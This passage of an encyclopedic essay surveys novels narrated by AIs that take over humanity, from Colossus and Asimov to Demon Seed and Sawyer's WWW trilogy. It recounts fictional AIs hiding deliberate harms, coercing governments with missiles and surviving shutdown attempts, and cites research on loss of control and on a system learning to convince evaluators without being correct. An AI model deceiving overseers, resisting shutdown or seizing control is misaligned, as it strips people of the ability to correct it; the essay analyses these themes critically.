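# Novels in which an artificial intelligence narrates its takeover of humanity

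## What counts as an AI takeover novel, and which ones the machine tells

In an AI takeover novel, artificial intelligence (AI) gains control of human affairs and people lose the power to reverse it. The idea is older than the electronic computer, and most versions follow the people who build, serve or fight the machine. In fewer books, the machine tells the story. It explains how it judged people unfit to run their affairs, what it did about that, and how life goes on under its rule. The machine is defending a takeover it gained from, so the reader has to work out how much of its account to believe.

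Researchers discussing machine takeover have cited fiction since at least 1951, when Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, said that people should expect machines to take control in the way that Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) mentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, lists Turing among the early figures who raised the concern, with the mathematicians I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Researchers have since given separate names to several things that novels tend to treat as one.

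### Takeover, loss of control and misalignment

An *AI takeover* is an event or process in which AI systems gain control of human affairs and people can no longer take it back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress would bring, describes a takeover as a loss of control to the AI systems themselves. The concern is that if AI systems can outsmart people and many of them pursue goals that do not fit human interests, they may prefer a world in which they are fully in control.

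*Loss of control* is the wider term, covering any case in which people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system, whether or not the system meant to rule them. Definitions differ over when control is lost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a strict definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and getting control back is either extremely costly or impossible. It also distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control because they rely on AI for so many decisions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, so an erratic program with no goals could qualify.

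*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) focuses on humans losing control, which can happen without any AI gaining it. For example, automated selection of online content can shape how users come to see the world. A takeover is therefore only one kind of loss of control. Novelists have an obvious reason to prefer it, since an AI ruler can be a character.

*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want, and it requires no malice. One source is goal misspecification, in which the system's target only approximates what its makers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made the system better at convincing human evaluators that its answers were correct without making them correct more often.

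A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A less capable AI could also take over if it controlled enough weapons or enough of the economy.

Some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for the severe cases. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use that ability, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it access and opportunity. The list also helps readers see which conditions a novelist has developed and which they have simply assumed.

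### The takeover seen from outside

An *AI narrator* is an artificial intelligence that tells all or part of a story in its own voice. Most takeover fiction has no AI narrator and shows the AI only through the people who deal with it. In some books the AI shares the narration with other narrators, as in Robert J. Sawyer's *WWW* trilogy (2009–2011) and Neal Shusterman's *Thunderhead* (2018). In others the AI narrates throughout.

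Stories that view the machine from outside came before stories that the machine narrates. Määttä, Bodén and Godhe note in *A Conversation on AI, Science Fiction, and Work* that accounts of the theme usually start with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which an artificial creature rebels against a maker who takes no responsibility for it. Butler replaced the single creature with machinery in general. Three chapters of *Erewhon* set out a treatise called "The Book of the Machines", which grew out of his 1863 article "Darwin among the Machines". Its argument is that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, while machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand; if the world lasts another twenty million years, there is no telling what machines will become, so it is safer to stop them now. The people of Erewhon accept this and ban machinery. No machine in the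 book has done anything yet, and the takeover is a forecast that humans make from a trend.

The revolt in AI takeover novels comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*, 1920), which also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. The robots are manufactured servants who grow steadily more capable, then turn on their masters in anger and kill most of humanity. In the process they destroy the secret of how to make more robots, so they face extinction too. Two robots save their kind when they spontaneously acquire love and compassion and become able to reproduce. The robots speak on stage, but a play of this sort has no narrator, and the audience can compare what they claim with what it has watched them do.

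Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) has no revolt. In 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines each manage the economy of one region of the Earth. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, learns that they have begun to make small errors that have hurt people and companies linked to the Society for Humanity, a movement against the Machines. He suspects that the Society has disobeyed the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he wants to suppress it. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and the Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole. Humanity needs the Machines for its peace and prosperity, so they do slight harm to the few who threaten them, and hide this so that people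 won't be angry.

This is a *protective takeover*, which the machine justifies as being for people's own good. But the reader gets this justification second-hand, from Calvin, who infers it from a pattern of errors. She defends it by arguing that people never controlled their future, since economic and environmental forces always drove them. Byerley is horrified at first. The reader hears two people discuss what the Machines must be thinking and has no more access to the Machines than they do.

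### From defence computer to ruler: *Colossus*

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) is the fullest example of the outside view, and it traces the machine's route to power step by step. The United States of North America builds Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains to control its nuclear weapons. The President hands over that control irreversibly, on the theory that a logical and impregnable machine will keep the peace better than nervous people can. Charles Forbin, the project's lead scientist, has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President is glad to be rid of the responsibility.

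Colossus then announces that a similar machine exists in the Soviet Union and asks for a direct link to it. The initiative surprises Forbin, but he agrees because the request seems to fit the machine's defensive mission. The Soviet machine, Guardian, asks its own makers for the same thing. Once linked, the two machines begin with mathematics and move on to scientific theories beyond human knowledge, too fast for either side's experts to follow. Both governments become alarmed and cut the link.

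The machines demand the link back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will intercept the other's missile until the link is restored. The leaders give in and the machines destroy the missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. After that, the two governments yield more and more. The machines tap the hotline between Moscow and Washington, aim both arsenals at the rest of the world, keep Forbin under constant watch and order the deaths of Guardian's own scientists, whom they consider redundant.

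Forbin organises a resistance and pretends to have a love affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, so that they can pass messages out of the machines' hearing. The resistance plans to disable the warheads slowly, under cover of routine maintenance. Meanwhile, Colossus proclaims its control of the world and orders Forbin to build a still more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight. It has also noticed the sabotage, and as punishment it detonates a tampered warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. Forbin asks the machine to kill him. Colossus replies that he and the rest of humanity will in time respect and even love it. Forbin swears that this will never happen, and the book's last word is "Never?"

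Jones assumes the machine's capability and concentrates on the setting. The President takes the decisive step before Colossus has shown any will of its own, and every later act of resistance fails because of that step. The machine's purpose also comes from its makers, who wanted an end to war and get one by means that no government would have chosen. Colossus talks about all this at length, to Forbin and to the world, but it does not narrate the novel. Its speeches are a ruler's statements to his subjects, and the reader can see the destruction while reading them.

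### What changes when the machine speaks

When the machine narrates, the reader no longer needs a character like Asimov's Susan Calvin to infer its motives, because the machine can explain them at whatever length it likes. But the reader loses an independent check on the machine's account. In *Colossus*, the deaths are facts of the story whatever the computer thinks of them. In a book that the computer narrates, the dead appear only if it mentions them, in the numbers and terms it chooses, and human objections appear only in its paraphrase or in scenes it has selected. The author can still leave clues that the account is false or partial.

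It is not always clear whether the narrator is a machine. In *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, an unnamed historian of the future looks back on the rise of data machines. Alfvén published the book in Swedish under the name Olof Johannesson. A historian of technology who sought money for a new edition on the funding site Manifund (2024) describes it as written from the perspective of a computer acting as a historian. In *The End of Man? by Olof Johannesson (Hannes Alfvén)* (2013), a blogger at Schlock Value had trouble deciding whether the narrator was human or computer, and supposed that Alfvén wanted it that way.

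The text supports the blogger's hesitation. The historian writes about "man" from a distance, credits him with being rather good at mathematics, and wonders whether "our society can afford mankind", which would be a strange question for a human to ask so calmly. Yet the historian also calls computers "they", and can only guess at what the most powerful of them intend. Alfvén also remarks that it had become difficult to tell whether a man or a computer had written a historical thesis. A computer narrator seems more likely, mainly because of the calm tone, but the text doesn't confirm it.

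Cover copy isn't much help in such cases either. The book's 1969 English paperback, retitled *The End of Man?*, advertised a nightmare battle between the last survivors and the Big Computer, but Schlock Value found no such battle in it.

The narrator of A. E. van Vogt's *Computerworld* (1983) is clearly an AI. It governs a whole city and never receives a personal name, according to SFcrowsnest's *Computerworld by AE Van Vogt (book review)*. The reviewer credits van Vogt with pioneering the theme, but if Alfvén's historian is a computer, the credit belongs to Alfvén, whose book came out seventeen years earlier.

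An AI narrator doesn't make a book a takeover novel, either. *A tale told by a machine* (2023), a book-length study of AI narrators, draws on novels such as *Ancillary Justice*, *Aurora* and *Klara and the Sun*, and is mainly about selfhood and what people might owe to machines. Zachary Mason's *Fabrications*, a series of fifteen stories with AI narrators, began as an attempt to write the mythology that AIs would tell themselves. Its narrators have no case to make for ruling anyone because, as Mason explains in Literary Hub's *Zachary Mason on Writing In the Voice of AI* (2026), they neither praise nor blame humanity and treat people as a given they have to work with.

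The table sets the earliest candidate beside a clear case and a recent contrast. It is a small selection.

| Year | Book | Who speaks | What the AI does to people | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Hannes Alfvén, *The Tale of the Big Computer* | A historian of the future, probably a computer | Computers take over intellectual work, schooling, law and government, with people's willing help. After a collapse that kills many, they run every vital function without human intervention. | Supercomputers calculate whether to go on supporting people, and how many. No answer has come yet, and the historian awaits it with complete confidence. |
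| 1983 | A. E. van Vogt, *Computerworld* | The unnamed computer that governs | It runs trillions of automatic functions, and takes and stores the "personal energy" of millions of people. | Rebels try to restore the energy to its owners. The store gives the computer an evil self-awareness, and it kills several people, among them the colonel it served. |
| 2026 | Zachary Mason, *Fabrications* | A series of AI narrators | No takeover: the narrators treat humanity as a fact of their world. | Fifteen separate stories, so no single ending. |

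Other novels with a machine speaker include John Sladek's *Tik-Tok* (1983), Dean Koontz's rewritten *Demon Seed* (1997), Max Harms's *Crystal Society* (2016), C. Robert Cargill's *Sea of Rust* (2017), Debbie Urbanski's *After World* (2023) and Stuart Turton's *The Last Murder at the End of the World* (2024). This list is not based on a census of the genre. The publisher of *A tale told by a machine* describes a "recent proliferation" of texts with machine narrators but gives no number. Counting them would be hard because many takeover novels are self-published and few of those attract reviews. Kirkus Reviews covered one, Bernard Doucette's *Higher Intelligence* (2025), in which a malevolent AI engineers a plague. The review presents it as the story of the billionaire who tries to undo the damage, which would place it with the older books that show the machine from outside.

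## How the machine tells the story

A novelist who makes a machine the narrator has to decide what it could know, whom it is addressing and what it wants to leave out. These choices determine how much of its account of the takeover the reader can check. Literary theorists' concepts of focalisation and the unreliable narrator are useful here, though both apply a little differently when the narrator is a computer.

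### Voice, focalisation and trust

*Focalisation* concerns whose perceptions and knowledge limit what a passage can include. The French critic Gérard Genette separated it from voice in the 1970s, because the voice telling a story often differs from the perspective it follows. An old man describing his childhood uses an adult's vocabulary, but he may include only what he understood as a child. Marco Caracciolo, in *Narrative Form and Negotiation in Cultural Narratology*, treats voice and focalisation as forms with ideological consequences, because form guides how a story engages with ideas, though it does not determine the outcome.

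A machine narrator with archives, cameras and microphones can describe a scene it never attended, or tell it from the viewpoint of somebody now dead. A human narrator who did this would have to explain how they knew, but readers rarely expect a machine to explain because they assume it has the recordings. Recordings don't contain thoughts, however, so when a machine narrator reports what a person felt, it is usually guessing, and it may choose the guess that makes it look better.

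An *unreliable narrator* is one whose account the text gives the reader reason to doubt. The American critic Wayne C. Booth introduced the term in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), and James Phelan later distinguished between narrators who get the facts wrong, misunderstand them, or judge them by bad values. Readers tend to assume that a computer has a perfect memory, so they usually doubt its understanding and values instead. A machine that has taken power could give the exact number of the dead and still consider the deaths justified. The text must give readers a reason for doubt, such as a contradiction, another character's words, or an event that the narrator describes without understanding it.

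### Where the narrator stands

The oldest device is to have the machine narrate as a historian from a later age, as Hannes Alfvén did in 1966. This narrator knows how everything turned out and can draw on the whole archive. Its readers already live under the new order, so it has little need to persuade them and leaves much unexplained. Like other official historians, it has a motive to hide things because it writes for the winning side, and nobody is left who could publish another account.

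A machine that narrates as a defendant is in a weaker position than one that writes a history. It speaks to people who have power over it and know at least part of what it did. It can't leave out its crimes, so it admits what its accusers can prove and makes excuses. This makes a plea easier to check than a history. The plea also suits a failed takeover, since a machine still in charge has nobody to plead with. Koontz's computer in the 1997 *Demon Seed* pleads in this way. John Sladek's robot Tik-Tok also confesses, but with more enjoyment than remorse.

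In a log or report, the narrator can almost disappear. Literary Hub printed one of the stories in Zachary Mason's *Fabrications* as *Notes on Ethology* (2026). The story is a bulleted list. Ethology is the study of animal behaviour, and the animals here are human beings. The notes record that humans have access to only a tiny fraction of the information passing through their brains. Dominant males shape human communities by fighting over resources and mates, and most humans are miserable as a result. Now and then a subordinate male takes power by promising to abolish rank, and everyone is surprised when he behaves like every dominant male before him.

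The notes have no stated reader, but the author writes as if to colleagues, calling people "they" and AIs "us". In a report of this kind, the author doesn't defend itself because it expects no accusation. It also leaves itself out, so the reader has to infer its circumstances from stray remarks. In one note it mentions that "historically" nobody could copy a human mind, so by the time of writing somebody can. In another it asks how much awareness a universe needs to exist, and whether a bacterium, a dog or a human being would be enough, before adding "One of us?" The question looks like a technical aside, but in it the author ranks itself above humans and the other animals it describes.

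An AI with many bodies can narrate from several viewpoints at once. The first-person narrator of Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013) used to be a warship, the *Justice of Toren*, in the service of an empire called the Radch, as a reviewer for Strange Horizons explains. The ship's AI controlled a large number of human bodies, called ancillaries, and perceived through all of them, so it can report a conversation indoors and a crowd outdoors in the same paragraph, which no human witness could do. It addresses nobody in particular, and it delays telling something it did under orders while it was still a ship.

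The last technique is a narrator who watches through every nearby device, as in Pip Adam's 2026 novel *kluge*. According to NZ Review of Books' *kluge by Pip Adam* (2026), an AI speaks from about 120 years in the future about its former body, which belonged to a company's "Head of People and Ideas". It pieces the story together from digital messages and from anything near that body that could record. It tells the story as a stand-up comedy special, to an audience it says it can't make out.

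The narrator of Adam has plenty of data but often struggles to interpret it. When it watches its body look at a sunset, it gives the time as 7.50pm but describes the feeling by citing what many people's bodies reportedly feel at sunsets. During one office conversation, it admits that it can't tell what its body is hoping to gain. Stuart Turton's Abi, by contrast, can hear people's thoughts.

In a takeover novel, the narrator's watching is also a means of control, and every private conversation it quotes is evidence that it was listening. In *kluge*, though, the power belongs to the despot of a dying technology company, a man the narrator calls HIM. The book belongs in a discussion of machine voices, but the review describes no machine takeover, and on that evidence it isn't a takeover novel.

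### *Demon Seed*, told twice

Dean Koontz wrote *Demon Seed* in 1972, published it in 1973 and rewrote it for a 1997 reissue. Both versions have roughly the same plot. A computer called Proteus takes over Susan Harris's automated house, locks her in and plans to make her bear a child that will carry its mind. The takeover covers only one household, but SFBook's review, *Demon Seed* (2013), describes the machine's larger aim as a new master race.

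Koontz told the same story twice with the narration arranged differently each time, so the pair comes close to an experiment, though not a clean one, since he changed much else. In *Demon Seed from a Koontz Perspective*, he recalls rereading the book after 25 years and finding it "more a clever idea than it was a novel". The technology had also dated, and he rewrote the book from the first page to the last. In Publishers Weekly's *Making the Past Perfect* (1998), he admitted that ego was one motive for revising his early work, and added that readers paying eight dollars for a paperback deserved better than the originals.

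The 1973 version alternates between Susan's viewpoint and the computer's. The fullest comparison of the two versions, The Bedlam Files' *Demon Seed*, describes the first Susan as a recluse who has feared men since her uncle sexually abused her as a child. Proteus occasionally interrupts her story with first-person remarks, including a scholarly explanation of why it is behaving so unlike a computer. It examines her with mechanical tendrils, impregnates her, and uses hypnotic suggestion to make her undress for it every night. When she miscarries, it begins again, this time intending to use the child's body to have sex with her. Rescuers arrive at the last minute. The book also includes a warning, not in the computer's voice, that men had been too busy with their petty differences to notice the threat growing behind them.

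In the 1997 version, Proteus tells the whole story, some time after people have discovered what it did to Susan. The novel opens with Proteus in darkness and silence, begging its makers to restore its senses. Connected Events Matter's *Demon Seed by Dean Koontz* quotes the appeal: "Let me see. Let me hear. Let me live." Proteus also asks them why they are being so cruel. Readers therefore see it as a prisoner in distress before they learn what it is accused of.

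The plea soon becomes an accusation. In a passage of *Demon Seed* that Hachette, its British publisher, reproduces, the machine reminds its makers that they hoped it would become conscious. It complains that they gave little thought to whether a conscious machine would develop needs and emotions. It calls this possible, then corrects itself to likely, and then to inevitable, a word it uses twice. Each correction strengthens the claim and makes the machine's own part in events seem smaller. By this reasoning, its makers are to blame for its needs, and perhaps also for whatever it did to satisfy them. The argument about its actions persuades only if the reader overlooks that having a need doesn't entitle anyone to imprison a woman.

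In the new version, the main thing the reader loses is direct access to Susan's thoughts. Koontz made her a stronger character, a designer of virtual-reality games. According to TV Tropes, she has built a therapy program in which she relives her father's abuse with the chance to fight back. When she runs the one scenario she had never tried, based on his threats to kill her if she resisted, she gains the courage to break Proteus's hold on the house and to kill Shenk, the man whose body Proteus has been using for physical tasks. Proteus narrates all this after she has defeated it, and although it could record her words and actions, it had to guess at her thoughts.

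The rewrite also removes Susan's account. Readers of the 1973 version could compare the computer's description of a scene with hers, but Proteus is now the only source for how it treated her, and because it is asking for mercy, it has every reason to say that it behaved well. The Bedlam Files notes that the Susan of 1997 gets through the book unmolested, and counts this among the ways Koontz tamed his material. Readers can't tell, however, whether the events are milder or Proteus is describing them more mildly. Koontz may not have intended this ambiguity, but it follows from making Proteus the only narrator.

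The two publishers' descriptions of Dean Koontz's rewritten *Demon Seed* give different impressions of the story because they start with different characters. The description on Koontz's website, where the book is listed as *Demon Seed (Revised Version)*, starts with Susan, who will suffer an act of terror in her own home and "against her will". Hachette's starts with the machine's complaint, then describes its plan to show Susan "the future. Their future." Someone who read only Hachette's description could take the book for a strange sort of courtship.

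Proteus shows itself to be an unreliable narrator mainly through its opinion of itself. "I am not bragging, because I do not suffer from an inflated ego," it says, in a line that The Bedlam Files quotes with some impatience. It also calls itself well balanced and talks about its desire for the actress Winona Ryder. The reader can accept that it means all this. In Phelan's terms, the failure is in its understanding, because it repeats its own words accurately but doesn't realize how they sound. It shows the same flaw when it complains about being shut up in the dark after shutting Susan up in her own house, a parallel that doesn't seem to trouble it.

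The machine's first-person plea has mostly failed to win it sympathy. ABCtales' *Book Review* compares the narration to the rant of a gifted but disturbed child or the confession of an unusually articulate psychopath, with no trace of self-awareness. SFBook's reviewer sometimes wanted to applaud the machine's intellect and sometimes to unplug it. TV Tropes calls its claims to love Susan flimsier than in the original. These readers recoiled even though the machine is less brutal in the rewrite and has much more time to explain itself. Part of the reason is surely that Susan is braver and easier to admire, but Koontz also uses the long self-defence to have the machine say more that damns it.

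According to ABCtales, Dean Koontz wrote in an afterword to *Demon Seed* that he saw the novel as a satire on male attitudes such as possessiveness and vanity. That explains why readers see through Proteus, the AI narrator, so quickly, since they have met men who talk like him. It also raises doubt about what the novel can teach readers about machines.

### Selfhood and human likeness

Heather Duerre Humann's *A tale told by a machine* treats the likeness between people and machine narrators as a subject in its own right. She argues that novels with AI narrators challenge humanist principles by suggesting that selfhood is an illusion, for people as well as machines. She also argues that these novels make a case for extending those principles to machines, because machines are not so different from people. The two claims fit together if the point is equality, since a machine's lack of a unified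 self is no reason to treat it worse if the human one was always partly a fiction. Otherwise the claims seem to conflict, because there seems little point in giving machines the rights of a self if nobody has one.

Humann opens with *Ancillary Justice*, which suits both halves. In one strand, the narrator is still a ship. The Lord of the Radch orders it to shoot Lieutenant Awn, an officer it is devoted to. It obeys, then turns the gun on the Lord. The Lord has the ship destroyed, and a single ancillary escapes. In the other strand, nearly twenty years later, that survivor is hunting the Lord, who also lives in thousands of bodies and has begun a secret war against herself. At the end, the narrator kills several of these bodies, the war comes into the open, and one faction of the Lord gives the narrator a new ship to command. Neither of the two many-bodied minds, one human and one artificial,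 is a single self with a single will.

Leckie builds the problem into the narrator's pronouns. A short review titled *Ancillary Justice by Ann Leckie* picks out a moment when the narrator, bored, sings in three voices through three of its mouths near a temple plaza, while still calling itself "I". Those mouths used to belong to other people. Ancillaries are prisoners from conquered worlds whose minds the empire has overwritten so that a ship can use their bodies. When the narrator says "my bodies", it leaves out the people who lost them. This omission is easier to miss because the narrator is far more likeable than Proteus.

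Humann's choice of books may have biased her conclusion. The six novels she studies include *Klara and the Sun*, *All Systems Red* and *The Actuality*, and in most of them the narrator is vulnerable, a thing that people own, hire or hunt. Her chapter on *All Systems Red* is titled "From Object to Subject". Books like these give readers good reason to extend rights to machines. But a narrator that already rules the world, if it resembles people, may share their talent for self-deception and their liking for power. Readers who have learned from Klara to trust a machine's voice may be too quick to trust this one.

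*The storied lives of non-human narrators* (2014), by the narratologists Lars Bernaerts, Marco Caracciolo, Luc Herman and Bart Vervaeck, describes a "double dialectic of empathy and defamiliarization". Readers project human experience onto the animal, object or machine that is speaking, because that is how they follow any narrator. At the same time, the speaker's strangeness makes them reconsider what they took for granted about human life. Neither effect is automatic. *Empathy for the inanimate*, an experiment with 200 readers, found that stories with inanimate characters were less emotionally engaging than stories with living ones.

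The theory wasn't made for takeover novels, but it suggests why the form suits them. Each effect helps a machine defend its seizure of power. Empathy makes readers more willing to listen to it, and defamiliarisation makes human customs look arbitrary, which gives the machine a starting point for arguing that people shouldn't be in charge. Mason's note about the subordinate male who promises equality and then behaves like his predecessors is funny, and most readers would accept it as fair comment on revolutions. A machine with political ambitions could make the same remark, and the reader would then have to remember that the machine is also a subordinate making promises.

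### The objection that the narrator is too human

The doubt about Koontz's satire applies to all novels narrated by an AI. Readers can follow a narrator for three hundred pages only if it has motives they recognise and connects events much as they do. A real AI might do neither. These novels could therefore lead readers to imagine AI as far too human, and to expect a dangerous system to be proud, lonely or resentful and to give itself away as people do.

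Literary scholars have argued, without reference to AI, that narrative is shaped by human experience. In an essay for Critical Posthumanism, Caracciolo writes that narrative forms reflect the human body, mortality, attachments and ambitions for social standing. Readers also assume that a story's world resembles their own unless told otherwise. In *Animal Collectives*, O'Key (2020) goes further and blames the novel in particular. Plenty of novels have an animal that says "I", but he knows of no book-length story that a herd, flock or swarm tells as "we", even though billions of animals live that way. He argues that the novel developed around the private individual and turns whatever it depicts into one. In Yoko Tawada's *Memoirs of a Polar Bear*, a young bear refers to himself in the third person until another bear laughs at him. He then learns to say "I", which the book presents as part of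 growing up.

*Ancillary Justice* is a partial exception. Its narrator speaks from many bodies at once, like the cow in a Les Murray poem that O'Key quotes, which speaks for its whole herd as "all me". But Leckie destroys the ship and leaves the narrator with one body, one grief and one enemy, much like a typical revenge hero. O'Key would probably say the narrator becomes a single person again because of the novel form.

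An odd prose style isn't enough to make a narrator seem inhuman. In *Error Message*, Chandler Klang Smith recalls the "I forced a bot" jokes of about 2018, which pretended to be scripts by a program that had watched a thousand hours of television. The comedian Keaton Patti wrote them without any AI and made them sound mechanical by putting familiar material into stilted, alien language, so that two characters from *Friends* became Chandelier and Monocle. The reader translates such phrases back at once and finds an ordinary joke. Much robotic narration works the same way. Some of the code-like marks in *kluge* are decoration of this sort, as when the narrator puts office clichés between an equals sign and quotation marks. The narrator seems less human when it fails to understand what it has recorded.

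One answer to the objection is to accept it but deny that it matters. A reviewer for Strange Horizons held that decent AI stories are about human nature and were never really about sentient robots. This answer works for Koontz, who says he was writing about men. It is less useful to anyone who wants a novel to help them imagine a real machine in power, because even a perfect satire on possessive husbands could tell them nothing about that.

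A second answer is to explain within the story why the machine sounds human. Koontz's machine says that its makers gave it a "humanlike capacity for complex and rational thought", so readers should expect it to have a humanlike voice. Nnedi Okorafor limits the likeness in *Death of the Author*, which contains a second novel, *Rusted Robots*, about the robots who have inherited the Earth. Its narrator, quoted by another Strange Horizons reviewer, says that robots have humanlike emotions but insists that no machine could create stories, "Not truly." Such explanations make a particular machine plausible, but they don't address the possibility that a machine might reason in ways no narrator could convey.

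Mason's answer is more interesting because the book took him fifteen years. He told Literary Hub that his original plan for a mythology of AIs "didn't work at all". He kept returning to it, and after more than a decade he found a way to make something loosely related work. In the meantime he wrote *Void Star* (2017), which takes the opposite approach. Its godlike AIs produce most technological advances, and according to Electric Literature's *Artificial Intelligence & Climate Change* (2017), nobody really knows what they are thinking or what they want. That keeps them strange, but a narrator that opaque couldn't tell a story.

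"Notes on Ethology" avoids the difficulty by hardly being a story. It consists of observations, with no plot, hero or scenes. Caracciolo suggests that lists, archives and other non-narrative forms can help literature escape its human bias, and Mason's list supports him. The narrator raises the objection itself, noting that humans see faces in clouds and stones, and see AIs as degraded images of themselves, faster but colder and lower in station. According to the narrator, humans also assume that AIs find them fascinating and long to be like them. They take the emotions they share with reptiles to be the source of all value, and defend this belief "stridently".

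The notes describe people in the tone of a naturalist describing animals, which fits Mason's claim that his AIs neither praise nor blame humanity. The selection of facts is harsher, covering madness, misery, manipulation and servility, and very little that a person would be glad to read. The AI author lacks the loneliness and resentment that machine narrators usually have, but its dry wit and confidence in its own superiority still sound much like a human satirist's.

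Ted Chiang, whose novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* is about artificial minds, places more of the responsibility on the reader. In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), Charlie Jane Anders asked him how to write about sentient machines while technology companies borrow science fiction for their publicity. When Anders mentions one of her fictional AIs, people ask what point she is making about ChatGPT. Chiang replied that no writer can guarantee a correct reading. He suggested that a novelist can lower the risk by setting the story in the far future, an alternative past or an invented world, or by explaining how the fictional machine works so that nobody confuses it with a language model. These precautions make readers less likely to draw conclusions about existing products, but a machine in an invented world may still think exactly like a person.

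Caracciolo also defends a little anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human traits to things that aren't human. He cites the political theorist Jane Bennett, who thinks it can counter people's narcissism about being in charge of the world. In a takeover novel, a humanlike narrator can do this by making readers consider that something else might be running the world and might have reasons for doing so.

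Nearly all the clues that novelists plant about whether the narrator is lying are human traits. Proteus boasts and denies it, and it insists too much on its love. Even Mason's ethologist can't resist remarking on its own rank. Readers who practise on such narrators get better at spotting vanity and self-pity, but that skill would help them much less with a system that had neither.

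## How the machine comes to want something

A machine that only calculates has no reason to take over anything, so a takeover plot must give the machine an aim. In Robert J. Sawyer's *WWW* trilogy, a mind emerges unplanned on the internet and soon begins to want things. The narrator of Max Harms's *Crystal Society* has a goal from the moment it is created. In Gwern Branwen's short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", a training run produces the aim, which is the closest of the three to how engineers make present-day systems.

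### Waking up

The artificial mind in Sawyer's novels forms from lost data. Information crosses the internet in small packets, each with a counter that makes the network discard it if it travels for too long. Sawyer imagines that faulty software has corrupted the counter in billions of packets, as Logos Con Carne's *Sawyer* (2022) explains, so they never expire. As they travel, they flip between odd and even, like the ones and zeros in a computer. Together they form a cellular automaton, a grid in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. Simple rules can produce very complicated patterns on such a grid, and in the first book, *Wake* (2009), they produce the beginnings of a mind.

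It wakes when the Chinese government kills 10,000 peasants to contain an outbreak of bird flu and cuts the country off from the outside internet to keep out foreign reports. The cut splits the emerging mind in two, but hackers make holes in the barrier and the halves interact through them. As Sawyer explains in *Novel Synopsis Wake* (2009), the mind recognises something other than itself and so realises that it exists. It becomes aware of past and future and learns to count to three. When the government restores the connection, the halves merge into a cleverer and fully self-aware whole.

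Sawyer borrowed the idea of a split from the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who argued in 1976 that human consciousness arose when an older, divided kind of mind broke down. Sawyer points out the parallel in The Page 69 Test (2009), noting that his heroine is reading Jaynes's book.

The heroine is Caitlin Decter, who is fifteen and has been blind since birth. An implant gives her sight by sending the signals from one eye through an external computer, which also transmits them over the internet. The new mind finds this stream and learns to see through her eye. When she practises reading on a children's website, it learns the alphabet too and assumes the lessons are meant for it. She realises something is there and leads it to a dictionary, Wikipedia and the old books of Project Gutenberg. Once they can exchange messages, it asks her who it is and then names itself Webmind.

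Webmind narrates parts of Sawyer's WWW books in the first person, so readers can look for the moment when it starts to want something. *Five years of working on the WWW books* (2009) includes a discarded opening in which the narrator says that it thinks, therefore it exists, and that thinking is all it does. The published opening starts earlier, with a bare awareness that has no sense of time. Neither narrator wants anything. But on the first page of the second book, *Watch* (2010), Webmind says, "And I had things I needed to do." It is "hungry" to see the Hubble Space Telescope's pictures, which it can't decode, and it finds the wait for Caitlin's replies almost unbearable. When she says she has to stay in Canada and go to school, where it will see little that is new, it answers that it must investigate alternatives.

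Sawyer explains in detail how the mind becomes aware but says almost nothing about how awareness leads it to want things. Webmind theorises that people favour those who share their genes, and that this preference has driven evolution and shaped history, but it has no similar theory of its own motives. Nothing in its past rewarded curiosity or punished patience, yet it is as curious and impatient as a clever child. The reviewer of *WWW* at Kara.Reviews preferred the characters' discussions of cellular automata to the first-person passages. Most of the science is in those discussions, while the monologues depend on the reader accepting that a new mind would naturally want things.

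Caitlin attributes Webmind's kindness to its upbringing. When her mother cites *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as reasons for alarm, Caitlin replies that Webmind is far more likely to become peaceful with her family as its mentors than with soldiers or spies trying to control it. At first Webmind shows *deference*, which means letting people approve, correct or stop what it does. When Caitlin suggests keeping its existence quiet, it replies, "I am guided by your judgment."

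It later has other reasons for serving people. It would die if their infrastructure collapsed, and it has no creativity of its own, so human creativity is the one thing in the universe that really interests it. The first reason would disappear if machines could maintain the internet themselves. The second is a matter of taste, and Sawyer gave it a taste that suited the story he wanted to tell. He wanted a "win-win version" of the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours, and told File 770, in *Sawyer's WWW Trilogy Wins Artificial Intelligence Award*, that people should keep their liberty and dignity through it.

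His American officials don't share this confidence. Their standing plan is to destroy any such mind at once, but the internet has no off switch. Webmind introduces itself to the world by eliminating spam. By the third book, *Wonder* (2011), it has cured cancer and eased international tensions, according to Penguin Random House's *The WWW Trilogy Series*, and the Pentagon is recruiting hackers to delete it. Webmind survives. In the epilogue, billions of years later, the Sun is about to swell and destroy the Earth. Humanity has left for the stars with other machine minds, and Webmind, which can't leave the internet, speaks its own epitaph. People lost control of Webmind within weeks of its birth, in the sense that nobody could switch it off, and Sawyer presents this as good luck for them.

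### Whether self-awareness does any work

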